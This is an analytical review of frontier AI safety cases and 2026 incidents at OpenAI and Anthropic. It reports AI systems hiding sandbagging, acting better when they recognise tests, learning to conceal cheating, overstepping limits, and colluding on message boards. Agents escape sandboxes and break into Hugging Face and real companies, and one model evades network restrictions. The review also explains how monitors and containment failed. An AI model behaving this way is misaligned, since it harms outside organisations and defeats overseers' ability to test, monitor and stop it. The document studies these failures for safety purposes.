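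Abilities can also change quickly between model generations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra hid its sandbagging far better than GPT-5.6 Sol had. A similar jump between Anthropic's models would undermine both Claim 1 and the argument from continuity.

thezvi also expects a delay between gaining an ability and using it. A model that understands the cost of getting caught might not try a harmful strategy until it is likely to work, even if it has had the necessary skills for some time. In that case, the clean record of earlier models would say little about the next one. Continuity also cannot support Claim 1 entirely on its own, because a clean record is good evidence only if those earlier models could not hide.

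### When a model recognises the test

The most serious objection to this evidence is that models may recognise tests, in which case their good behaviour may not carry over to real work. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model is severely misaligned, and uses tests that never raise false alarms. If the tests catch 90 per cent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent. If models recognise most of the tests, so that the tests catch only 20 per cent, a clean result lowers it only to about 4 per cent.

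In 2025, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but it only mostly agreed with the claims about hiding and about dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to write out any effective plan for hiding its motives. METR objected that keeping quiet about bad motives, or noticing a test, might be simple enough to do "instinctually", without writing anything down. Anthropic's claim about hiding concerned complex tasks, so it did not cover these simpler behaviors.

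Training could teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. METR described one way this could happen through reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. If developers penalise the model each time they catch it cheating, it may learn to cheat more carefully. Anthropic observed that mentions of cheating in Opus 4's reasoning fell at the same rate as cheating in its code, and took this as evidence that the model was not learning to hide it. METR did not think it was clear what pattern a model learning to hide its cheating would produce.

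METR also asked for details after Anthropic told it that training had put negligible pressure on the model's visible reasoning. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave harmful thoughts out of its visible reasoning without getting rid of them. Anthropic's other changes during the review helped reduce the number of significant issues on METR's list from six to three, and minor issues from 17 to nine.

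Anthropic also wrote in the pilot that it had moved away from this kind of pressure with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. But the problem persisted in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that training had exposed models' visible reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in thezvi's words. This weakens the evidence for Claim 1, because much of that evidence depends on visible reasoning being informative.

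In its 2026 review, METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, but it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic had tried to limit the effect of models recognising tests by generating new scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognise these as artificial anyway, because a new scenario can still look like a test.

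METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch new dangerous abilities. Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and it did not use strong methods, such as further training, to test how well the model could hide.

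METR at first considered it a significant issue that Anthropic gave too little information about whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking. As with the pilot, Anthropic responded with more evidence, this time the results of additional scans, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. The scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the training environments, but Anthropic's staff did a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest.

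METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That record came from outside the tests, and a developer does not have one when it decides whether to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, so Anthropic could not expect such a record for that model at all.

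An Anthropic experiment shows how a model's recognition of a test can change the result. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores. The trained model cheated significantly less when they described a coding task as a test for cheating, whereas the same description had made no significant difference before the training. The model often wrote that it was holding back because the test called for good behaviour, so in those cases a monitor that read its reasoning could have noticed. If the model had learned to respond in the same way without writing about it, the tests would have made it look safer than it was.

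Models also fail some alignment tests even though they can recognise others. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The researchers saw signs of test awareness in some runs and could not rule out subtler forms. Their results show that alignment tests can still find serious problems, but not that a model with a clean result is safe.

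In August, Anthropic argued that its alignment tests lose only some of their value when a model recognises that it is being tested. thezvi thinks they lose much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the situation that matters most for a safety case. Unlike a well-aligned model, a misaligned one has a reason to behave differently when it recognises a test. thezvi finds some reassurance in interpretability research, which looks for evidence inside the model instead of in its behaviour. After the cybersecurity break-ins of 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

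METR's recommendations suggest ways to get stronger evidence. A developer could train a model to tell tests from real use, to find out how well it could do so if it tried. Similar training could show how much a model can hide from a monitor. Researchers could also plant subtle flaws in models and check whether auditors find them. Anthropic's auditors had found planted flaws before the pilot, but METR noted that these were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them revealed little about whether auditors would catch rare or sophisticated ones.

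### From "very low" to "low"

For most of the period from October 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". The summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card originally described the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. It also used "very low" for Opus 5, which it released after the August report's cut-off date of 15 July.

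In the August report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents and the uncertainty they had created, although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. It had become less confident, for example, that training would not accidentally produce the kind of broad misalignment that researchers had deliberately created.

This is a sound reason to change a rating even if no estimate of a particular pathway has changed. In the invented example above, raising the chance that Claim 1 is false from 5 to 10 per cent, with nothing else changed, increases the expected risk by about 70 per cent.

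Anthropic's view that "very low" might still be justified for the overall risk is harder to defend, because it rated the risk from engineered misalignment "low" and the overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi makes this objection and would have been inclined to rate the overall risk "medium". But thezvi also doubts that the labels have strict definitions, which makes it hard to say who is right. If "low" meant, for instance, a yearly chance of catastrophe between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, reviewers could at least debate whether the risk falls in that range.

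The rating had not changed by November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. This time thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with "low".

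## Checking what the threat model leaves out

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, yet its risk reports do not assess cyberattack as a separate threat. A threat can be missing from a safety case because the developer chose to leave it out or because nobody thought of it. A developer that chose to leave out a threat should have a reason that a reviewer can test, but the reviewer has to search for threats that nobody thought of.

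### Which risks each developer covers

Chemical and biological weapons are the only risk that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all list. The table compares Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
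|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate area |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Research list only | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |

Only Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta added loss of control in its latest update, and OpenAI may change its list when it finishes rewriting its framework.

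A company with a "no" in the table may still address the risk elsewhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, and Anthropic also covers legal duties beyond its policy in separate documents. But the main framework determines which risks get a threshold.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of the company's criteria, one of which is that the risk must be measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That requirement makes sense for a policy built on thresholds, which need something to measure, but a safety case that covers only OpenAI's tracked categories could miss a severe risk that is hard to measure.

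Google DeepMind chose its fields using internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research, and it continues to look for more fields. It does not give criteria that a reader could apply to a new risk. Frontierrisk's commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's February report has the most usable criteria. It gives priority to a threat on four grounds:

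1. The potential damage is high, and so is the likelihood.
2. AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create.
3. The scenario is plausible in light of history. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
4. Other factors favour it, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether the threat would give little early warning.

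Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. It argues that focusing on a few threats produces better safeguards than trying to analyse many.

### Applying Anthropic's criteria to cyberattack

The appendix that sets out these criteria mentions cyberattacks only as something Anthropic's threat intelligence team monitors. It doesn't explain why they are off the priority list, but a reviewer can apply the criteria to cyberattacks.

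AI's role in cyberattacks is clear. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model succeeded 84 per cent of the time on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. A jump of that size is also a specific reason to expect future attacks to differ from past ones. Work on cyberattacks would also help with other threats on Anthropic's list, since a model has to get past security before it can copy its own weights to outside computers.

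One reason to leave cyberattacks out of the threat model is that they are common, so defenders will probably see AI-assisted attacks increase before the worst one happens. Another possible reason is that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. thezvi understands this argument but still finds the exclusion odd. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The exclusion is defensible by that standard, although an attack on power or water systems could still kill many people.

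Anthropic's conduct suggests that it takes cyber risk very seriously. It restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities, although its policy did not require this, as hugobowne notes. It gave Claude Fable 5 classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In a policy framework for regulating frontier developers, Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks that the rules should prioritise.

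Anthropic has safeguards against cyber misuse, but its risk reports do not have to argue that those safeguards are enough. Anthropic's policy sets no cyber threshold, and the company has not published a rating of the remaining risk. OpenAI has a cyber threshold and rated Astra against it.

### Attackers that Anthropic leaves out of scope

A developer can also cover a risk but exclude some of the people who might cause it. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3, the stronger set of safeguards it applies to its more capable models) to resist persistent misuse and to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. The February report excludes three groups from both aims:

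- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

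Anthropic's explanation is that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

This explains why the company's security does not stop them, but it is a poor reason to leave them out of a safety case. A developer can reasonably exclude attackers who are unlikely to try, unlikely to succeed, or unable to do much harm if they succeed. Attackers who are too strong to stop are more likely to succeed, so the risk from them is higher. Suppose each of ten such groups has a 5 per cent chance of trying to steal a model's weights in a given year and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance that at least one of them gets the weights that year is then 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a safety case needs some estimate of this kind, even for attackers it places out of scope.

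Anthropic had a better argument for excluding insiders in May 2025, when it widened an exclusion that had covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It first released a model with ASL-3 protections that same month. According to the policy's changelog, the main danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees could steal the model anyway. Anthropic's concern about automated research was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft either.

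This argument is about how much harm the excluded people could cause, so evidence can count for or against it. It was plausible for models that mainly helped novices, but it is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons if it had no safeguards. A thief would have the model without its classifiers, and well-resourced attackers are the people most able to steal it. A single theft could therefore matter a great deal, even if nobody else got a copy.

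The exclusion also conflicts with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic says, a developer should make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not help even top-tier states cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone. Its own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, which it had begun by April 2026. In August, when Anthropic had not yet met the threshold, thezvi noted that the security of the weights was still at ASL-3. But Zinner reports that in November Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer in that position should address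 the attackers that Anthropic excludes.

Leaving out insiders may also weaken the argument about misaligned models. Anthropic's policy counts AI systems as insiders in its plans for monitoring the company's own development work. A model that writes much of a company's code may have similar access to a trusted engineer. Some controls would hinder both, such as limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems and requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. But if Anthropic does not think its security would stop a skilled human insider, it needs separate evidence that the same security would stop a skilled model.

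### How marginal risk can hide a threat

A developer can include a threat and still make it look small by counting only marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what already exists. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

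Suppose three companies offer similar models with weak safeguards. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if no such model is available and 1 per cent if at least one is, because an attacker needs only one. Each company works out the risk with and without its own model:

marginal risk = risk with all three models − risk with the other two = 1% − 1% = 0

Each of the three companies can correctly report that it adds nothing, but together they have added 0.9 percentage points, and none of their safety cases includes this increase.

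Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If only one company withdrew its model, the risk would stay at 1 per cent and the public would lose the benefits of that model. But a marginal risk of zero does not show that the model is safe. It also gives a company no reason to improve its safeguards, although everyone would be safer if all three improved theirs.

Anthropic therefore also reports absolute risk, defined as the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, each company would have to report 1 per cent. Anthropic explains in its policy that society's risk depends on what all developers do, and promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs explicit approval from the board and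 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, before approving the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

These extra duties apply only when Anthropic itself concludes that the industry-wide risk is high. In February it rated all four of its threats low or very low, so the duties did not apply.

Absolute risk defined this way can also understate the danger. Suppose a fourth company has much better safeguards, and the yearly risk would be 0.2 per cent if everyone copied it. That company would report an absolute risk of 0.2 per cent and a marginal risk close to zero, while the actual risk stayed at 1 per cent. Readers would need a third figure for the risk from all available models.

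Comparisons with competitors can also lower security standards. Google DeepMind may accept security below its recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company did this, they could all have equally strong security without anyone having shown that it was sufficient.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic's argument about misaligned models covers eight pathways, so it also needs a reason to think that pathways outside the list add little risk. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is meant to provide that reason.

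*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post explaining the August report, says the support for this claim is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause harm, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has a strong case that each pathway is either unlikely or likely to be stopped. The post describes this support as unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic did its best.

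thezvi rejects the claim with a comparison from machine learning. To find out whether a model has learned a general skill, researchers test it on a "held out test set", which is a set of examples they kept out of its training. Good results on the training examples might only show that the model memorised them. In the same way, a developer that lists eight threats and prepares for those eight has not shown that it could handle a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample of surprises only if the developer had built its defences without considering them. thezvi also thinks that Anthropic often picks the clearest form of a threat, argues that this form is unlikely, and then treats the whole threat as unlikely.

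The best reply is that most of Anthropic's defences are not specific to one pathway. If a model has no dangerous goals and cannot hide what it does, it is unlikely to cause deliberate harm by any route, listed or not. The pathways are also broad. The blog post groups them into four pairs, which cover interfering with safety research, helping future misaligned models, escaping control, and harming other organisations. Anthropic's automated monitors look for anything that contributes to the eight pathways and for general warning signs, such as deceiving users, weakening security, sabotaging a task and trying to avoid observation.

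This reply works fairly well for a new kind of deliberate plot, but less well for harm that no model intends. Anthropic's February sabotage threat model included models that make "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but the August version leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. thezvi argues that such harm matters, because most of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July was a side effect of pursuing other aims. The agents also unintentionally corrupted part of OpenAI's training process.

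In thezvi's paraphrase, the report defines "severe" misalignment as misalignment that could contribute to a priority risk pathway. Anthropic's argument that severe misalignment is unlikely therefore does not strictly cover misalignment that could cause a catastrophe in some other way. Much of the evidence may still apply to such misalignment, but Anthropic would have to show that it does.

A developer could test Claim 7 more directly by asking a second team to write its own list without seeing the first. Biologists estimate animal populations from two samples in a similar way:

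estimated total = first list × second list ÷ pathways on both lists

Suppose the first team lists 8 pathways, the second lists 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16. The teams have found 13 different pathways between them, so about three are still missing. Two teams from the same company will probably think alike, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Even so, an overlap of only two or three would be strong evidence against the claim. The developer could then run a held-out test by checking whether its existing safeguards would stop the pathways that only the second team found.

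Monitoring can also look for unexpected behavior. thezvi suggests that monitors should flag anything they cannot explain, as well as anything that looks harmful. Anthropic does not monitor steps in which a model uses no tools, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. thezvi objects that a developer should never leave any activity entirely unchecked, even if it cannot think of anything that could go wrong there. Anthropic could follow that advice with little effort by checking a small random sample of these steps.

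### The missing case in the argument about automated research

METR found a gap of this kind in Anthropic's February report. The threat is that AI could speed up research so much that one country or company gains a dangerous advantage, or that AI development outruns attempts to keep it safe. Anthropic rated the risk very low, mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research in important fields. METR objected that AI could also contribute to the threat by substantially speeding up AI research before it automates all of it.

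AI could speed up research substantially even if it is far from automating all of it. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, and automating 80 per cent makes it five times as fast. Real gains would be smaller, because researchers also have to wait for computing power and experiments.

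Anthropic's policy at the time already had a threshold for AI that accelerates progress enough to fit two years' worth into one, but the argument in the risk report was mainly about full automation. Comparing the two documents would have been enough to find this gap.

METR also thought the evidence was weak. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important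 field.

Anthropic planned to revise the section in response. METR took the planned changes into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and no longer had any complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. It still found that the argument missed substantial acceleration before full automation.

The August report covers acceleration in more depth. According to thezvi, Anthropic now tracks the pace of AI progress, and in August it thought AI was speeding up that progress but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of acceleration extreme enough to multiply the effective scale of AI training by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

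The threat model may still have a gap. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Its reason is that progress might then continue at a steady rate. However, if those factors eased, for instance because the company bought more computing power, the pace could jump without any further improvement in AI's research ability. A developer would need to state in its safety case how likely that is.

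### Searching for hazards before arguing that a system is safe

Safety engineers try to find gaps like these before they write the argument. In the usual process, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, engineers first identify hazards and hazardous events. They then assess, control and monitor the risk from each, set an acceptable level of risk, and formally record all of this. The safety case draws on that record, so a reviewer can ask how the engineers searched for hazards as well as what they found.

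Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Developers usually write them when deciding whether to deploy a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing how it copes with bird strikes is only one step among many. Without safety work throughout development, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made.

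Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a misuse threshold needs effective deployment safeguards before external release, but not before internal use or further development. But Axios reports that Anthropic routinely trains and tests many exploratory models it does not intend to release, including Model 2.

Practice is changing, though. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely inside the company, and first tried it in places with better controls. According to thezvi, this kind of review is much shorter than a full one, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's September guidelines cover an earlier point, the reinforcement learning stage of training. Feakins and colleagues would probably still call this incomplete, because they object to dividing a safety case into separate stages when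 a decision at one stage affects the others.

An early search is limited because nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do, whereas engineers know what an engine is for before they build it. But developers can still examine some decisions in advance. Feakins and colleagues give examples such as whether to change the training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to build a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to read.

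One common search method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for industrial plants. The team writes down what each part of the system should do, then applies a fixed list of prompts to find ways it could do something else. For example, if a developer uses an AI agent to clean training data, the team might write that before each training run, the agent should check every document, remove those with dangerous instructions, and record what it removed.

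| Prompt | What could happen | Possible result | Do the eight pathways cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | A wrong setting lets one supplier's documents skip the check | The new model learns dangerous instructions | No |
| Less | The agent checks only the first pages of long documents | The new model learns dangerous instructions | Only if deliberate |
| More | The agent also removes descriptions of AI misbehaviour | A monitor trained on the data misses real misbehaviour | Only if deliberate |
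| As well as | The agent rewrites some of the documents it keeps | The new model picks up a hidden flaw | Only if deliberate |
| Late | Training starts before the agent has finished | The new model learns from unchecked data | No |
| Other than | The agent records removals that it did not make | Staff trust data that is still dangerous | Only if deliberate |

The team would then rate each hazard and choose a control. For example, it could plant a few harmless marked documents in every supplier's data, some of them near the end of long files, and block the training run until the agent had removed them all. That would catch an agent that skipped a supplier, checked only part of the data or tried to start training too early, whether or not it was misaligned. To find rewritten documents, the team would need to compare the data before and after cleaning.

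A HAZOP covers only the system that the team describes. If Anthropic's engineers had run one but left the contractor platforms off their diagram, the prompts would not have led them to the missing filters. The prompts are also about ways a system could depart from its design, so they do not help the team find harm from a system that works as planned. AI that automates research perfectly could still upset the balance of power between countries, and the team would have to ask what happens if everything goes right to find that hazard.

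## When events contradict an assumption

Analysts use a HAZOP to identify possible failures before they happen. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also learned about gaps in their threat models from actual failures, mostly during tests of how well models can attack computer systems. Developers run these tests without the classifiers and monitors that protect a released product, to measure everything the model can do. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, so containment was a critical assumption.

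### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

In early July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack software through a specified flaw. OpenAI assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with each other.

Both assumptions were wrong. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents reached the public internet from 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

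For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

The investigators also reached a different view of the motive. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The difference matters for a threat model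 because a developer worried about stolen answers would hide the answers better, which would not have removed this motive.

METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

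Parts of OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before July, as the company's report shows.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
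| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

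OpenAI therefore responded 11 days after the July escape began and 54 days after agents first got online in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The discovery was also partly luck, because the alert on 19 July was triggered by an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

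OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes it knew about, but they failed because it had trained the research model while those routes were open. A purely technical review could miss this cause. Within about a day of the restart, agents had set up a new message board by another method. OpenAI later found that during one of the model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and had sometimes been rewarded for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

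OpenAI had also assumed that the test's tasks were solvable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Agents that kept working on a task they could not solve had more time to look for a way around it.

OpenAI afterwards shut down the research model and removed the shared service from the test environment. It also revised its threat model in general terms, writing that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction or proceeds only as fast as human attackers can coordinate. It now wants several independent controls for each security goal.

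Making controls independent is the difficult part, because one flaw can defeat two controls that depend on the same software. In July, one shared service let agents both communicate and reach the internet.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six test runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra for OpenAI, had built all the test environments.

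Anthropic assumed that these environments had no internet connection and told Claude so in its instructions. A misconfiguration had left them connected without either company knowing, so the models did not have to break out of the environments to reach the internet.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

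The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, from April until late July, and the January incident for about seven months, until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the activity either.

Anthropic at first missed the January incident because its search also relied on an assumption about which runs could have had an internet connection. It found the missing transcripts only while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as severe. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, although it relies on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

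Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. On 30 July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had said.

Anthropic tested the earlier explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about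 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The first explanation describes an operational failure, which a developer can fix by closing the connection. Under the second, the model might also behave recklessly where it is supposed to have internet access. Uncertainty about which explanation was right contributed to Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August.

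Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs in real time. Instructions should also forbid the model to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet, because a prohibition still applies if the model does have access.

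Anthropic says its large security effort in the spring left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The gap resembles the one on its contractor platforms. In both cases, people or models worked in an environment run by another company, and Anthropic relied on conditions there that it had not checked. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has also disclosed models reaching real organisations during tests.

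### The September incident and the missing step

By September, OpenAI was writing down its assumptions, and when another model got online on 20 September, the company could name the ones involved. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", it said in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

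During training, the model had to complete a search task using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send a test question to a public chatbot. After that worked, it sent 18 more questions, most of them about the task. The harm was slight, but the safety case had ruled out the model reaching a live outside service.

The assumption about monitoring held. Business Today reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run was expected to stop automatically and did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

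The safety case depended on an unstated premise that a person or an automatic system would act on an alert in time to prevent harm. The events of 27 June had already shown that this could fail, since responders found the message board and let the test continue. A reviewer could have found the premise by considering a scenario in which monitoring detects the escape and nobody stops the run.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and added blocking controls at two independent layers. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, although its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. This shows that a penalty during training does not guarantee that a model will stay within its limits.

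OpenAI then worked on the missing step. The Indian Express reports that the company's guidelines of 29 September recommend alerts that reach an on-call person and pause the run automatically. By November, OpenAI had a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research team having to build its own off switch. This removes the technical delay but does not help if staff are unsure whether to give the order, which was part of the problem in September. A safety case therefore also needs to specify who decides and on what evidence.

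### Containment, monitoring and the replay

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its new position that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is not enough to contain a highly capable model. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors all internal use of models with tools. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls around the model.

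OpenAI also tests the containment continually. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should not have access to. This is clearly better than assuming that a sandbox works, because the attackers are as capable as the company can make them. A failed attack is still only moderate evidence of safety, because the testing models might not use their full capabilities, and a model in training might become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox.

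The most striking evidence on monitoring comes from OpenAI's test of its new monitors on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that this replay is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation, and that the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the July tests.

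The replay shows that the new monitors can detect the escape from the records, and that an alert could have come early enough to matter. These findings are worthwhile because a monitor that missed a known incident would be hard to defend.

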